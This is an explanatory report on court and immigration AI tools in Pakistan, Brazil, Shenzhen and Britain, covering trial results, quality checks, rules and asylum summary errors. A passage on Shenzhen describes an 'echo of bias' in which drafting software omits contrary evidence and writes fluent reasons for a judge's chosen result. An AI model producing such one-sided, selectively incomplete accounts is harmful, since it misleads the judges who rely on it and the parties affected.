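The researchers did not detect a rise in appeals, which might have occurred if judges were resolving cases faster by deciding them badly. An increase of 20 percentage points in exposure was associated with about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, against an average of 19. This fall is tiny, and it is not statistically significant under the strictest correction for testing several outcomes at once.

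The appeals in the data go to other judges within the same trial-court system. Appeals to the High Courts and reversals take years, so the data do not yet include them. Many appeals against rulings from late 2024 would also have arrived too late to be included.

A change in the mix of cases could have hidden a problem. An average district resolved 16,717 criminal and 12,097 civil cases a year, but recorded only ten criminal appeals, compared with 460 civil ones. The researchers' separate estimates for the two types imply that most of the extra resolved cases were criminal. The appeal rate could therefore fall just because criminal cases, which are rarely appealed in these courts, made up more of the total.

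Even a perfect count of appeals would measure dissatisfaction more directly than error. Some people appeal correct rulings to gain time, and some accept wrong ones because they cannot afford a lawyer. Parties are most likely to appeal over errors they can see. If JudgeGPT missed a precedent that would have helped a tenant, and neither she nor the judge knew of it, she would have no reason to raise it in an appeal.

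### Quality scores from another language model

The researchers also collected about 4,000 judgments from before and after the courses. Pakistan does not systematically digitise lower-court judgments, so the judges submitted their own as coursework. They may have chosen their better judgments, and the main comparison of quality covers only 259 judges.

GPT-5-mini, a later OpenAI model, compared an earlier and a later judgment by the same judge and chose the better one on clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning. It chose the later judgment in about 59% of pairs from judges with JudgeGPT training and 42% of pairs from the control group. The estimated improvement is on the edge of statistical significance and is not significant under a stricter test. Part of the gap arises because the control group's later judgments scored worse than its earlier ones, which nobody has explained.

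To validate the scores, two Pakistani lawyers compared 90 pairs of judgments without knowing which came first. Excluding ties, the lawyers agreed with each other 73.0% of the time and with GPT-5-mini 70.6% of the time. Where both lawyers preferred the same judgment, the model's choice matched theirs in 75.9% of cases. Chance would produce agreement about half the time, so the model's scores reflect something that lawyers recognise as quality, and they are about as reliable as a second lawyer's assessments.

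In that task, the lawyers and the model reviewed only the draft, without the case file, so they could judge whether the facts were clearly presented but not whether they were true or complete. Wingate's July order might have scored well on such a test, since its false claims were plausible and supported the result. The test also rewards clear prose, which language models are good at writing.

Detection software found more AI-written text in the trained judges' rulings, about 8.5 percentage points more than the control group's 15%. Length and readability did not change noticeably, and neither did the language judges used about women or Islam. The researchers also counted references to statutes and precedents. They estimate a fall of almost three per judgment from an average of about seven, but the margin of error includes both no change and a much larger fall. The Decoder's *An AI system helped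 Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* is therefore too confident in reporting that the number of legal arguments held steady.

### What judges asked for

JudgeGPT stored what judges typed, which provides rare evidence of what officials who sign decisions want from a drafting tool. The researchers used a language model to sort the requests, first by task and then by the judge's apparent intent. Averaged over 805 judges, about 40% of requests were general legal questions, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person when filing a family suit. Another 17% asked JudgeGPT to improve existing text, 15% to write new text, and 12% to find specific statutes or cases. Only 4% asked it to summarize or answer questions about a document the judge had pasted in, so judges rarely used it to read parts of the case file for them.

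In about 8% of requests, judges asked who should win or what the ruling should be. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and ended by asking "what should be the fate of case?"

Judges sought information in nearly 60% of requests. In about a fifth, they had already made the decision and wanted help with the text, which is close to outcome-first drafting. Another fifth were what the researchers call "substantive AI delegation", in which the judge supplied little beyond the facts and asked the tool to choose the result, produce the reasoning or write the opinion.

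The Decoder calls this "only about a fifth", but whether that is small depends on what the judges did next. The language model that sorted the requests was given the judges' prompts but not JudgeGPT's answers, and nobody matched the conversations to the final rulings. A judge who asks whether to grant bail may want a second opinion on a view they have already formed, or may copy out the answer, and it is often impossible to tell which from the prompt alone.

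The JudgeGPT course changed what judges asked the tool to do. Judges who took it used the tool more to improve text and write summaries than judges who had the tool and the general course. They used it less for open legal questions, where invented answers are a greater danger. They were also more likely to decide for themselves and ask the tool to carry out the decision. According to IEEE Spectrum, training lowered the share of inappropriate delegation, but the paper's discussion of this result doesn't include a figure for the reduction.

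A lower share of delegating requests can still mean more delegation, because the course also increased use about eightfold. If the course halved that share from 40% to 20%, a trained judge sending 212 prompts would delegate about 42 times, while a judge with only the general course, sending 25 prompts, would delegate ten times. Training may have made each request safer while increasing the number of decisions in which the tool played a substantial part.

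### The case for JudgeGPT

Delays also harm people. A tenant who waits years for a ruling may have moved away by the time she wins, and a defendant may spend those years in jail. Mehmood told IEEE Spectrum that judges thought the tool was worth trying "to reduce people's suffering" because the delays were so long. One judge in the trial said that their caseload had not fallen below 1,000 in over a decade, and that finding precedents used to take hours.

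Ash argues that judges already use AI, so the realistic alternative to JudgeGPT is a commercial chatbot with no Pakistani library and no training for judges. The control group's answers support him, since more than half of the judges without JudgeGPT reported using AI every week. A tool with footnotes and a course on checking them is therefore very likely an improvement, even if the gain in resolved cases turns out to be smaller than 6.3%.

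JudgeGPT is also cheap, with computing costs averaging less than $2,400 a month for all users together. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that it saves $38.50 for every dollar spent, assuming that eight judges with the tool could do the work of ten without it. They acknowledge that no court has cut any posts, and that the estimate leaves out the labour of building and maintaining the system. The estimate also relies on the doubtful figure of 38.5 extra cases per judge each month. But even a far smaller gain would cover the computing costs.

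GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the researchers have since updated both the model and the library. According to The Decoder, newer models should produce larger gains because they write better and make things up less often. They can also search several times with different wording, which should improve recall.

### Reading and checking

The judge with more than 1,000 cases said that JudgeGPT now summarizes "10 pages of a precedent" in seconds. So at least one judge reads less of the case law than before. The researchers did not measure how common this is, or whether judges also read less of the case file.

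In the survey, trained judges reported spending about as many hours on research as the control group, and no more on administration. Mehmood and colleagues take this as evidence that judges became more productive instead of working longer. But if judges resolved a third more cases in the same hours, their time for research and writing fell from about 36 minutes per case to 27. They could have saved those nine minutes by typing and searching faster or by reading less. The trial cannot establish which explanation is right, although only less reading would threaten oversight.

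John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology at La Trobe University in Australia, accepts that the judges dealt with more cases more quickly but doubts that the trial shows better justice. He thinks AI can help if judges carefully check what it produces. In October 2026 the barrister Salahuddin Ahmed warned in Geo News' *AI use in judicial rulings can lead to erroneous judgments* that using AI in rulings could lead courts into error. The trial did not test this, because it did not count errors.

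Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges who use JudgeGPT to verify the references it gives them. In a ruling reported in 24NewsHD's *Artificial intelligence can’t substitute judge’s decision-making*, Justice Mansoor Ali Shah described AI as only an assistant "tool". Shah also advised on JudgeGPT's development, and the researchers who built it also designed its evaluation.

Researchers could measure how well judges check AI drafts, for example by inserting false citations and omitting relevant precedents in practice drafts, then counting how many of these errors the judges find, as in laboratory studies of reviewers. The Pakistani courses already had assignments that could have included such a test. JudgeGPT could also record whether a judge opens any footnotes before copying an answer. Leaving a footnote unopened would be fairly good evidence that the judge hadn't checked that source in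 JudgeGPT, though opening it wouldn't prove that they had read the passage.

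## Court-run systems that sort cases and draft judgments in Brazil and Shenzhen

Pakistan's judges could choose whether to open JudgeGPT. But Brazil's top courts and the courts of Shenzhen, a city of 18 million people in southern China, have built AI into the systems their staff use to process cases. A judge there may read machine-written text at several points in a case, so it matters whether the judge reads each text before or after forming a view.

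### Brazil's numbered themes

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (STF) has eleven seats. Its president, Fachin (2026), said when he opened the judicial year that 4,463 cases had reached the justices for decision during the recess from 20 December 2025 to 31 January 2026. Almost three-quarters (3,287) were appeals.

The main type is the extraordinary appeal, in which the losing party argues that a lower court's ruling breaches the constitution. The appellant must also show "general repercussion", meaning that the question matters to people beyond the two parties. The court numbers each such question it takes up and calls it a theme, and there are now well over a thousand themes.

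The court then rules on each question once. Until it rules, lower courts hold cases that raise the same question, and then they apply the ruling to all of them. If the court finds that a question lacks general repercussion, appeals that raise only that question fail. Someone therefore has to match each incoming appeal to the right theme or establish that it has none. Court staff used to do this by hand, from files that can contain dozens of documents, many of them poor scans.

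### How VICTOR assigns a theme

The STF and the University of Brasília developed VICTOR, a set of machine-learning models, to help with this matching. Software turns the scanned pages into text, and one model labels each document by type, such as the appeal or the judgment being appealed. Another model uses the text to estimate the probability that the appeal belongs to each theme. An appeal can belong to several themes, so the model has a separate yes-or-no output for each.

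In *Topic Modelling Lawsuits*, Luz (2020) describes the project's data as 45,532 extraordinary appeals, with labels for 28 themes and one class for everything else. To make such long files manageable, Luz tested topic models, which group words that tend to occur together, so that "pension", "retirement" and "contribution" might form one topic. The model then describes each appeal as a mixture of topics, perhaps 60% pensions and 25% court procedure, and a classifier predicts the theme from these percentages. Luz tried models with 10 to 1,000 topics.

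A classifier can score high accuracy on a test like this and still miss rare themes. Suppose 50 of 10,000 appeals belong to a certain theme. A classifier that never assigns the theme is right about 9,950 appeals, or 99.5%, but its recall is zero because it misses every appeal it was meant to find. This problem has already occurred with the STF's own court documents. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical model, sorted them by type with high overall accuracy but failed on the rarer types.

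The labels also limit what a test can measure. A model trained on 28 themes has to put appeals on any other theme, including those the court has created since, into "everything else" until someone retrains it. And because people labelled the appeals, a high score for the model means that its answers match theirs, including where they were wrong.

Suppose a retired teacher appeals because her state cut her pension without giving her a hearing. Her file is full of pension figures, and the classifier assigns it to a theme about how states calculate pensions. If the court hasn't yet decided that theme, her case may wait years for a ruling on an issue she didn't raise. If it has, the lower court will apply a ruling that doesn't address her complaint. If the theme lacks general repercussion, her appeal ends.

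Brazil's code of civil procedure lets a party whose case is on hold argue that it differs from the theme and ask for it to proceed, but the party's lawyer must first notice that the theme was wrongly assigned. A staff member could also catch the mistake by reading the party's complaint, but will probably approve the label "pension calculation" if the file is full of pension calculations.

Missing a theme usually does less harm than assigning the wrong one, because the appeal then goes forward as an individual case and the people who work on it may recognise the theme themselves. A cautious court would therefore set the classifier to assign a theme only when its estimate is high, even though staff would have to sort more appeals by hand.

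### MARIA and the Superior Court of Justice's tools

VICTOR only sorts appeals. In December 2024, the STF introduced MARIA, a tool that drafts text. Correio da Manhã (2024) describes its first three uses. MARIA drafts headnotes, the short summaries printed at the top of a ruling, from the opinion a justice has already written. It drafts the report in an appeal, the part of a decision that recounts what the case is about and what has happened so far. It also produces a first analysis of complaints that a lower court has disobeyed the STF. The court's staff built the headnote function and connected it to the electronic case system, where users can edit the draft directly.

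Headnotes are a fairly safe place to start, because the justice has finished reasoning and the reviewer can compare the draft with a few pages of text. In a University of Brasília dissertation evaluating these drafts, Burgos found that the tool moves staff from writing whole headnotes to critically reviewing drafts. Burgos also found gains in efficiency and possible gains in quality, and identified the points that human reviewers should prioritize. Errors still matter in a country with numbered themes, because busy lawyers and judges may read only the headnote.

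The report is harder to check because its source is the case file, and the justice may read the report before deciding anything. If the draft for the retired teacher's appeal describes a dispute about pension calculation and doesn't mention the missing hearing, it repeats VICTOR's mistake.

The style of a decision does little to help a reader find such gaps. Silva, also in a University of Brasília dissertation, compared ten real decisions by single STF justices in criminal appeals with ten that an AI system wrote from the same material. The two sets had much the same structure. Silva studied the language of the decisions and the image of the judge it conveys, so the comparison does not show whether the AI's decisions were legally correct.

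The Superior Court of Justice (STJ) is Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional questions of federal law. In its 2024–25 report, the STJ named overload as its main problem and said that, without action, the overload would damage the court's work and reputation. It temporarily called in 300 judges to help in its justices' chambers, took on 193 new staff and invested in generative AI. Its drafting tool, STJ Logos, can write the report section of a decision and a first analysis of whether an appeal is admissible.

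The court is also working on tools to make decisions more consistent. Committee minutes published by the STJ (2025) record plans for sorting cases by theme and for a "personalised knowledge base" in which each justice's chambers can organise its own material. Justice Paulo Sérgio Domingues expected the knowledge base to standardise drafts and reduce inconsistencies. This is a good aim, because two people with the same claim should get the same answer whichever assistant handles the file. But a draft built from a chambers' earlier decisions starts from a view the justice formed in other cases. Someone still has to check whether the new case is different, and a standard draft makes that check easier to skip.

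### What Resolution 615 requires

The National Council of Justice, which oversees Brazil's courts, set rules for these tools in Resolution 615/2025. Judges may use generative AI as an aid, but they must check and revise what it produces and remain fully responsible for the decision. The resolution classes tools as high-risk if they weigh evidence or reach conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts. It classes tools that write supporting text for decisions as low-risk if the judge supervises the work, settles the final version and gives the instructions, especially on the merits.

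That condition comes close to requiring judges to decide the outcome before the AI drafts the judgment. But the resolution does not forbid judges from giving instructions after reading an AI summary.

A judge who uses generative AI to help write a decision may choose whether to say so in the decision. The court's internal system must record the use automatically, so that the court can compile statistics and audit the tools. The parties therefore may not know about the AI, although the court does. This would still be an improvement on Esquel, where only a leftover line revealed the chatbot. The Council's resolution binds the STJ but not the STF, which built VICTOR and MARIA and is outside the Council's authority.

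### A case in the Shenzhen system

In China, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court launched its system on 28 June 2024, after taking eleven judges off other work to help design it. The system is built on a Chinese language model further trained on statutes, judgments and legal scholarship, which looks up the law in an official database before it writes. Citing a white paper that the courts published in September, 吴 (2026) reports in *从辅助办案到数智原生* that the system now covers more than 90% of the types of civil, administrative and criminal case in the city.

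The system first checks whether a new claim is complete. It then extracts the parties, dates, sums of money and evidence from the electronic file and builds an index. According to the white paper, this can cut a day of reading to tens of minutes in some cases, after which the judge corrects and completes the result. Before the hearing, the system lists the points in dispute and suggests questions for the judge to ask. The court considers this most useful for inexperienced judges.

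The system also works during hearings. In Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, senior judge Fu Luqi described a complex loan dispute in which it flagged inconsistencies in the loan agreements and interest rates. Fu asked the parties about them, and the long-running dispute ended in a single hearing. A judge who handles company cases told Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, that "AI does not forget," while judges may overlook some details even when they write down all the facts.

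These examples deserve weight because tired judges miss things, and the software caught what a person would have missed. But they are single cases chosen by the judges, and no one has published a count of how often the system's index leaves out an important document. A judge who reads for half an hour instead of a day is less likely to notice the omission.

After the hearing, the judge decides what happened, which law applies and who wins. The system then drafts a judgment from those conclusions, and the judge revises it. Liu and Li (2024) describe the same order in *How do judges use large language models?* and expect it to last however good the models become, because judges remain accountable for the result. Liu visited about twenty judges and developers between July and November 2024, so this account doesn't depend only on the court's publicity.

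The court's rules, set out in *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (孟 and 刘, 2026), make the order compulsory. The court issued this guide with three research institutions. It covers AI agents, which the court added this year and which plan and carry out several steps by themselves. The judge must expressly decide which evidence to accept, what the facts are, how the law applies and who wins. The system may not offer "judgment suggestions" or "one-click conclusions" and must block requests for them. An agent may not skip the points at which the judge has to confirm a decision.

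The guide also warns that excessive delegation, in which a judge types "generate the judgment" without working through the facts or the law, could hollow out the judge's powers. A confirmation step makes such delegation harder, but a judge can click through four confirmations without thinking about any of them.

Liu, the best-known academic observer of the system, also helped write its rules as one of the guide's two authors. His research with Li is still the most useful outside account, and it is more critical than the court's own. But no outside team has reported testing whether the blocks work or how judges behave at the confirmation steps.

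### Official figures from Shenzhen

The court says that by 31 August 2026 the system had helped read the files in 609,000 cases, assisted in 269,000 hearings and helped write 678,000 documents. The last figure may include procedural papers as well as judgments.

*AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) cites a statement by the court that each judge finished an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before. According to the white paper, the appeal rate fell by 48%, and the rate at which higher courts changed rulings or sent them back fell by 65%. If these figures are right, people in Shenzhen get rulings sooner and have fewer reasons to challenge them.

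The court does not credit the software with all of this. The white paper also mentions changes in case management, more specialised judges and efforts to motivate staff. The court's early figures also suggest that fewer judges were sharing the work, or that the court had changed how it counted them. In the three months after the launch, the total number of finished civil and commercial cases rose by 31% from a year earlier, but the number per judge rose by 48.5%, which implies a drop of about 12% in the number of judges counted.

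Fewer reversals would be weaker evidence of better judgments in Shenzhen than they normally are, because the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court hears appeals from the city's district courts and both levels use the same system. If the software overlooks a receipt when it indexes a file, it may do so again when an appeal judge opens the case. Herrmann has the same worry about a shared bench memo, but in Shenzhen the judges who share the software include those who are supposed to check the ruling.

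Caseloads also limit how much judges can check. A judge who finishes 744 cases in 250 eight-hour days has about two hours and 40 minutes for each, including the hearing, compared with about four hours at the previous year's average of 495 cases. Many cases are simple, and the judges who handle small loans told Liu they barely need the system. But a judge who wants to go back to the file in a complicated case has to take time from other cases.

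Researchers could check the court's claims by reading the judgments, but many are not public. 第一财经's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026), an interview with Liu, reports that China's national website added 19.2 million judgments in 2020, about 5 million in 2023 and nearly 11 million in 2025. Liu wants courts to publish all judgments and considers public scrutiny the most important way to keep people's trust. The interview cites a recent survey in which fewer than a fifth of Chinese internet users were willing to trust language models in the justice system.

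### The rule that AI may not replace the judge

The Shenzhen system operates under the national AI policy that the Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院) set in its 2022 opinion, *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见*. The opinion set courts the goals of having a fairly complete set of AI tools by 2025 and substantially reducing judges' routine work by 2030. It also states that "AI should never replace a judge in making a judicial decision" (translated by Sprick, 2026, in *AI for China’s Courts*), however far the technology advances. AI output may serve only as a reference, and the judge bears the responsibility.

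As the court describes it, the Shenzhen system follows this rule. But the rule is easy to satisfy, because a judge who reads a machine's proposed ruling and signs it has still formally made the decision. In *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线*, 陈 and 徐 (2026) argue that human control requires more than a signature, and that the judge must understand what the output is based on, check the key facts and rules, and be able to reject it. They also reject the usual line between clerical work, which AI may do, and judgment, which it may not. Sorting cases, ranking precedents and summarising evidence look clerical, but they affect what a judge sees first and how the judge understands the case. Dominguez Braswell made the same point about bench memos in American chambers.

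Sprick, who studies Chinese law at the University of Cologne, also considers subtle influence a greater risk than full automation. Judges may take comfort in letting software "share responsibility" for a difficult or politically sensitive ruling. Chinese policy requires judicial AI to follow the state's "core socialist values", so its advice in such a case would not be neutral. He bases this argument on how the models are developed and tested, and presents no evidence that they have changed particular rulings.

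Liu and Sprick disagree on how far to trust these models to get the law right. Liu considers the risk of invented law very low in Shenzhen because Chinese judgments rest on statutes and do not cite earlier cases as authority, and the system retrieves the statutes from an official database. Sprick points to a Chinese benchmark on which models predicted sentences well but did much worse when they had to cite specific articles or apply them properly. Retrieval should fix many of the wrong citations, but it helps less with application, since a model can quote the right article and still misapply it.

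By September 2026, 23 courts in 11 provinces were testing functions of the Shenzhen system on the national case-handling platform, according to 第一现场's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026). In November, the Supreme People's Court consulted legislators, scholars, lawyers and ministries on a new opinion on AI-assisted adjudication. 最高人民法院's *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026) reports that the participants agreed the judge should lead and that courts must not pursue efficiency at the expense of quality. Some asked for ethical tests before a tool goes into use, monitoring while it runs and a separate chapter of prohibitions. Li, Liu's co-author, was among the scholars who spoke.

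### What the judge has decided before the text appears

Whether judges commit to a view before they see the AI's text varies within both Brazil and China, because each court uses AI for several kinds of text.

| Text or label | What the software works from | Has the judge decided the case? |
|---|---|---|
| VICTOR's theme (STF) | The papers in the appeal | No |
| MARIA's report (STF) | The papers in the appeal | Usually not |
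| MARIA's headnote (STF) | The justice's written opinion | Yes |
| STJ Logos's admissibility analysis | The papers in the appeal | Usually not |
| File index and list of disputed points (Shenzhen) | The electronic case file | No |
| Questions for the hearing (Shenzhen) | The claim, the facts and the disputed points | No |
| Reasons for the judgment (Shenzhen) | The judge's findings and chosen outcome | Yes, under the court's rules |

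Shenzhen has a clearer rule than Brazil for the most important text, the reasons. But before the judge reaches the reasons, they may have read an AI summary of the file, asked the parties questions suggested by AI and worked from an AI list of the issues. If the list in the tenant's case omitted the date the notice arrived, the judge could decide freely and still not consider it. In Brazil, the STF uses AI to assign an appeal to a theme before a justice has seen it, and an appeal assigned to the wrong theme can end without anyone drafting reasons about the appellant's real complaint.

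Courts have good reason to make the judge choose the outcome before the system drafts the reasons. A finished draft may anchor a judge who has no view yet, while a judge who has already decided can compare the draft with that decision and notice a difference. Deciding first also makes responsibility clearer. The Shenzhen system logs the points at which the judge decides, so the court could show that the judge entered the outcome before the reasons were drafted. The Colombian judge who published his ChatGPT questions could only say that he had decided first. A log would help a losing party only if she or the appeal court could see it.

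### Reasons made to fit the result

Outcome-first drafting prevents the software from choosing the winner, but it does not protect against a judge's bad decision. Suppose the judge in the tenant's case enters a finding that the notice was in time. To support that finding, the system can cite the landlord's statement, quote the right article, and either explain that the delivery receipt on page 61 is unreliable or leave it out. If the judge had found for the tenant, the system could have written an equally fluent judgment that relied on the receipt, so in both cases the judge sees an orderly argument for something they already believed.

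Liu calls this an "echo of bias". The bias starts with the judge, and the software returns the judge's first view with selected facts and a well-built argument, which may make the judge more certain. A better model could make this worse, because its reasons would be more convincing. Liu told his interviewer that there is not yet enough evidence for the effect, and the experiment he and Li ran with real judges gave mixed results.

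The evidence is firmer on what judges lose when they don't write. In an earlier experiment by Liu, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, serving Chinese judges decided a case, some after receiving information designed to make them dislike the defendant. Some judges had to write down their reasons before deciding, while others decided straight away. The dislike had significantly less effect on those who wrote first. This supports the Massachusetts court's view in *Cormier* that setting out reasons improves a decision.

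The judges in that experiment benefited from writing before they decided. In Shenzhen, the software writes the draft after the judge decides, so the judge may never do the kind of writing that helped those judges. A judge like the one in *Anderson* may also skip it, but in Shenzhen no opposing lawyer can object to the draft before it becomes the judgment.

Defenders can answer that, even without AI, few overworked judges write careful reasons before deciding. A judge with 744 cases a year may have decided first and filled in a template later, before the court had a language model. Like Ash in Pakistan, Liu also compares the court's system with the commercial chatbots that judges already use privately. He considers the court's system safer and its risks small. He is probably right about invented law and leaked files, but his argument is weaker on bias, which an official database and a log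 do nothing to correct.

A court could still have the judge decide before the system drafts, while recovering some of the benefit of writing the judgment personally. Before entering an outcome, the judge would type a few sentences on the decisive facts and the losing side's best point, and the system would draft from those sentences as well as the outcome. This would take a few minutes per case. In the tenant's case, the judge would have to answer her point about the late notice before the system wrote anything.

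## Case summaries and template reasons in British and Canadian immigration decisions

Under the Shenzhen court's strictest rule, its system may draft the reasons for a judgment only after the judge has decided. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses AI earlier. One of its two asylum tools summarises what an applicant said at interview, and the other searches official information about the applicant's country. Neither tool writes the decision letter, so they can affect the result only through what the caseworker learns or misses before deciding.

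Canadian visa officers were already working from extracts of case files before ChatGPT existed. Their software, Chinook, displays parts of many applications in a spreadsheet and offers standard wording for refusals. The Canadian immigration department says Chinook is not AI, but it is relevant here because applicants have for years asked judges whether an officer who works this way has really decided the case.

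### From the interview to the decision letter

People who flee a country often have few documents to prove why they left, so the interview can be the main evidence in an asylum claim. A Home Office caseworker asks questions for about two hours, and the transcript can run to more than 50 pages. A caseworker then reads the transcript, compares it with what the department knows about the country, and writes a letter granting or refusing asylum. This caseworker signs the decision and has no clerk, so an AI summary of the transcript serves the same purpose as the bench memo a clerk writes for a judge.

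The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the interview transcript into a short document that helps a caseworker learn the case or return to it after a gap. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chatbot that finds and summarises the Home Office's country notes, which cover questions such as whether the police protect women from violent husbands. Caseworkers use it when preparing for the interview and when writing the decision. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes both tools as aids that cannot decide a claim, and states that caseworkers must open the full country note.

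Both tools run on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. The department gave the search tool to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tried the summary tool in two eight-week rounds in the same two offices. Sixty caseworkers used it in the first round and 45 in the second, while 15 others in each round worked without it. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those with the tool took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes with the tool and 72 without.

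The search tool had a single trial in two other offices, with 50 users and 30 caseworkers for comparison. Users saved about 12 minutes preparing for an interview and 25 writing the decision. Nobody tested the two tools together, so it is not known whether using both would save the full hour per case (these 37 minutes plus the other 23).

The time savings are probably real, since many users also described them in interviews, but their size is uncertain. Caseworkers reported their own times, the department chose offices because they were available, not because they were typical, and its evaluation does not mention assigning the tool to caseworkers at random.

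Technical specialists checked every summary before it reached a caseworker. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. This protected the applicants, but it meant the pilot could not show what happens when a caseworker relies on a seriously flawed summary.

The department measured decision quality only roughly. Reviewers scored a sample of decisions from each group and found similar shares satisfactory, but the evaluation does not give the sample size. Even if reviewers had scored all 429 logged cases, chance could have produced a gap of about 11 percentage points between the groups, so they could easily have missed a moderate fall in quality. The summaries used for these decisions were also ones that specialists had already approved.

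None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed about the summary tool felt it had influenced their decisions, but people often don't notice when something they have read anchors their judgment. In a survey answered by 26 of the first 60 users, 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information. Almost a quarter were not fully confident in them. The summaries gave no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some users said the lack of references reduced the time they saved.

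Users said the information and references the search tool provides were enough for 82% of their queries, but only 54% of survey respondents said they would keep using it.

### A date missing from a summary

Suppose a shopkeeper tells a Home Office interviewer that soldiers detained him twice, and the AI tool then summarises the transcript.

| | Transcript | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| First detention | Question 22: soldiers took him from his shop in May 2019 and held him for three weeks | "Soldiers detained the claimant in May 2019 and held him for three weeks." |
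| Second detention | Question 61: soldiers came back in October 2022 and held him for four months | "Soldiers held the claimant for four months and beat him." |

Both sentences in the summary are true, but without "October 2022" the second reads like another account of the first detention. The man seems to have said that the same detention lasted three weeks and then that it lasted four months. Caseworkers judge credibility partly by consistency, and few people would confuse three weeks in a cell with four months. A caseworker who had only the summary would therefore have a sensible reason to disbelieve him about the detention, and would probably also doubt the beating and his reasons for leaving.

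The refusal letter might then tell him that he gave inconsistent accounts of how long soldiers held him. A manager doing a draft-only review would find that reason clear and sufficient. A manager doing a file review would find the mistake, since searching the transcript for "four months" leads to question 61. But someone has to suspect the summary first, and this one appears to have found a real inconsistency in the applicant's account.

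A caseworker who had conducted the interview might well remember two arrests, which is a real safeguard in Britain. In a survey for *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), 73% of caseworkers said that in their unit the interviewer always or often decides the claim too. Tuckett, the chief inspector of borders and immigration, also found that caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year, typically after about 11 months. When an interviewer leaves before deciding, the next caseworker has only the written record and is the most likely to want a summary.

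The shopkeeper can appeal, and his lawyer can point to question 61. But he may wait a long time for a hearing, and a tribunal may still wonder why his story first looked inconsistent. He cannot correct the summary before the decision. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that applicants may correct the record of their interview but may not see the summary made from it.

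The same kind of omission can help an applicant whose account is false. If he had given two different lengths for a single detention and the summary included only one, his account would look consistent. He would have no reason to complain about the grant, so this error would be even less likely to be discovered.

### Twenty-three minutes of reading

Ministers say that the summary tool saves 23 minutes and that caseworkers still read every document. Illingworth thinks these claims conflict, because the pilot measured how long caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts. He thinks the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

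A summary can save time even when the caseworker reads the whole transcript, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster. A caseworker who conducted the interview may only need reminding. Caseworkers in the pilot still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, so Illingworth goes too far in describing the summary as what the decision-maker "actually reads". The pilot recorded how long caseworkers took but not which pages they opened, so it cannot show whether they read everything quickly or skipped parts.

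Work pressure makes skipping more likely. Tuckett reports that managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, and that 84% of the 252 caseworkers who answered the survey thought senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work over its quality. Some interviewers had asked applicants to keep their answers short. If managers raise targets to use up the 23 minutes saved, a caseworker who distrusts a summary will have to find time elsewhere to check it.

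### Checks since the rollout

Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 45 (22%) failed. They gave 56 failed or flagged summaries a second review, and 30 of those failed it, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the failure rate for all summaries was probably between 16% and 28%.

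Open Rights Group contrasts these results with the 9% that specialists removed from the pilot. The two checks used different tests, which weakens the comparison. In the new check, a summary fails if specialists consider it useless for getting to know the case, or if it scores badly for factual consistency with the transcript. Specialists also score whether it left out the most important facts, but Illingworth found that a low score on this cannot make a summary fail. The 22% may therefore include summaries that were accurate but unhelpful, and exclude some with serious omissions. The shopkeeper's summary might have passed, since both its sentences match the transcript.

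The department is stricter with its own staff. Under the scoring system that Tuckett reproduces, a serious omission in a caseworker's decision counts as a significant error, and one such error makes the decision unsatisfactory.

The sample was also small. Open Rights Group estimates that the Home Office processed about 70,000 cases in those four months, so a sample of 203 would be 0.3%. The true share may be somewhat higher. The department has not said how many summaries the tool produced, but AIDA's *Regular procedure* reports 160,077 asylum outcomes in the whole of 2025, including withdrawn claims, or about 53,000 in four months. Even a 1% sample would be a weak check on a tool that had just failed more than a fifth of its tests. In the pilot, specialists had read every summary.

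Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email, but they sent only seven reports in four months. They may have found few faults, or compared few summaries with the transcripts. The search tool now has even less oversight. Anna Turley, the minister responsible for asylum, confirmed in August that testing had stopped.

### The case for the tools

Asylum decisions were poor before the summary tool arrived. Tuckett calculated that 54% of the decisions sampled in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, against a target of 75%. Another 40% had serious faults but probably the right outcome, and 6% were probably wrong. Inspectors who read case files found that caseworkers failed to explore important facts and recorded them badly. A good summary could help an inexperienced caseworker explore and record those facts, and the department could probably reduce errors by replacing its 2024 model with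 a current one.

Taking the official tools away would not keep AI out of asylum work. Thirty-eight of the 252 surveyed caseworkers said they had used other AI tools, and inspectors found evidence that staff had improperly used Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. By contrast, the Home Office keeps an auditable log of every question caseworkers put to the policy search tool, according to *Asylum*, its written answer to Parliament.

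A Moroccan woman whose refusal reached a British judge this year said she had fled with her child from a forced marriage. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use*, the Home Office told her that a country note dated July 2021 showed that Morocco offered enough protection for women in her position. *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (Betty de G., 2026) reports that a senior judge found that this note had probably never existed. Nobody has established that AI invented it. A caseworker who followed the rule for the search tool and tried to open the full note would have discovered that it was missing.

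### Objections and the department's reply

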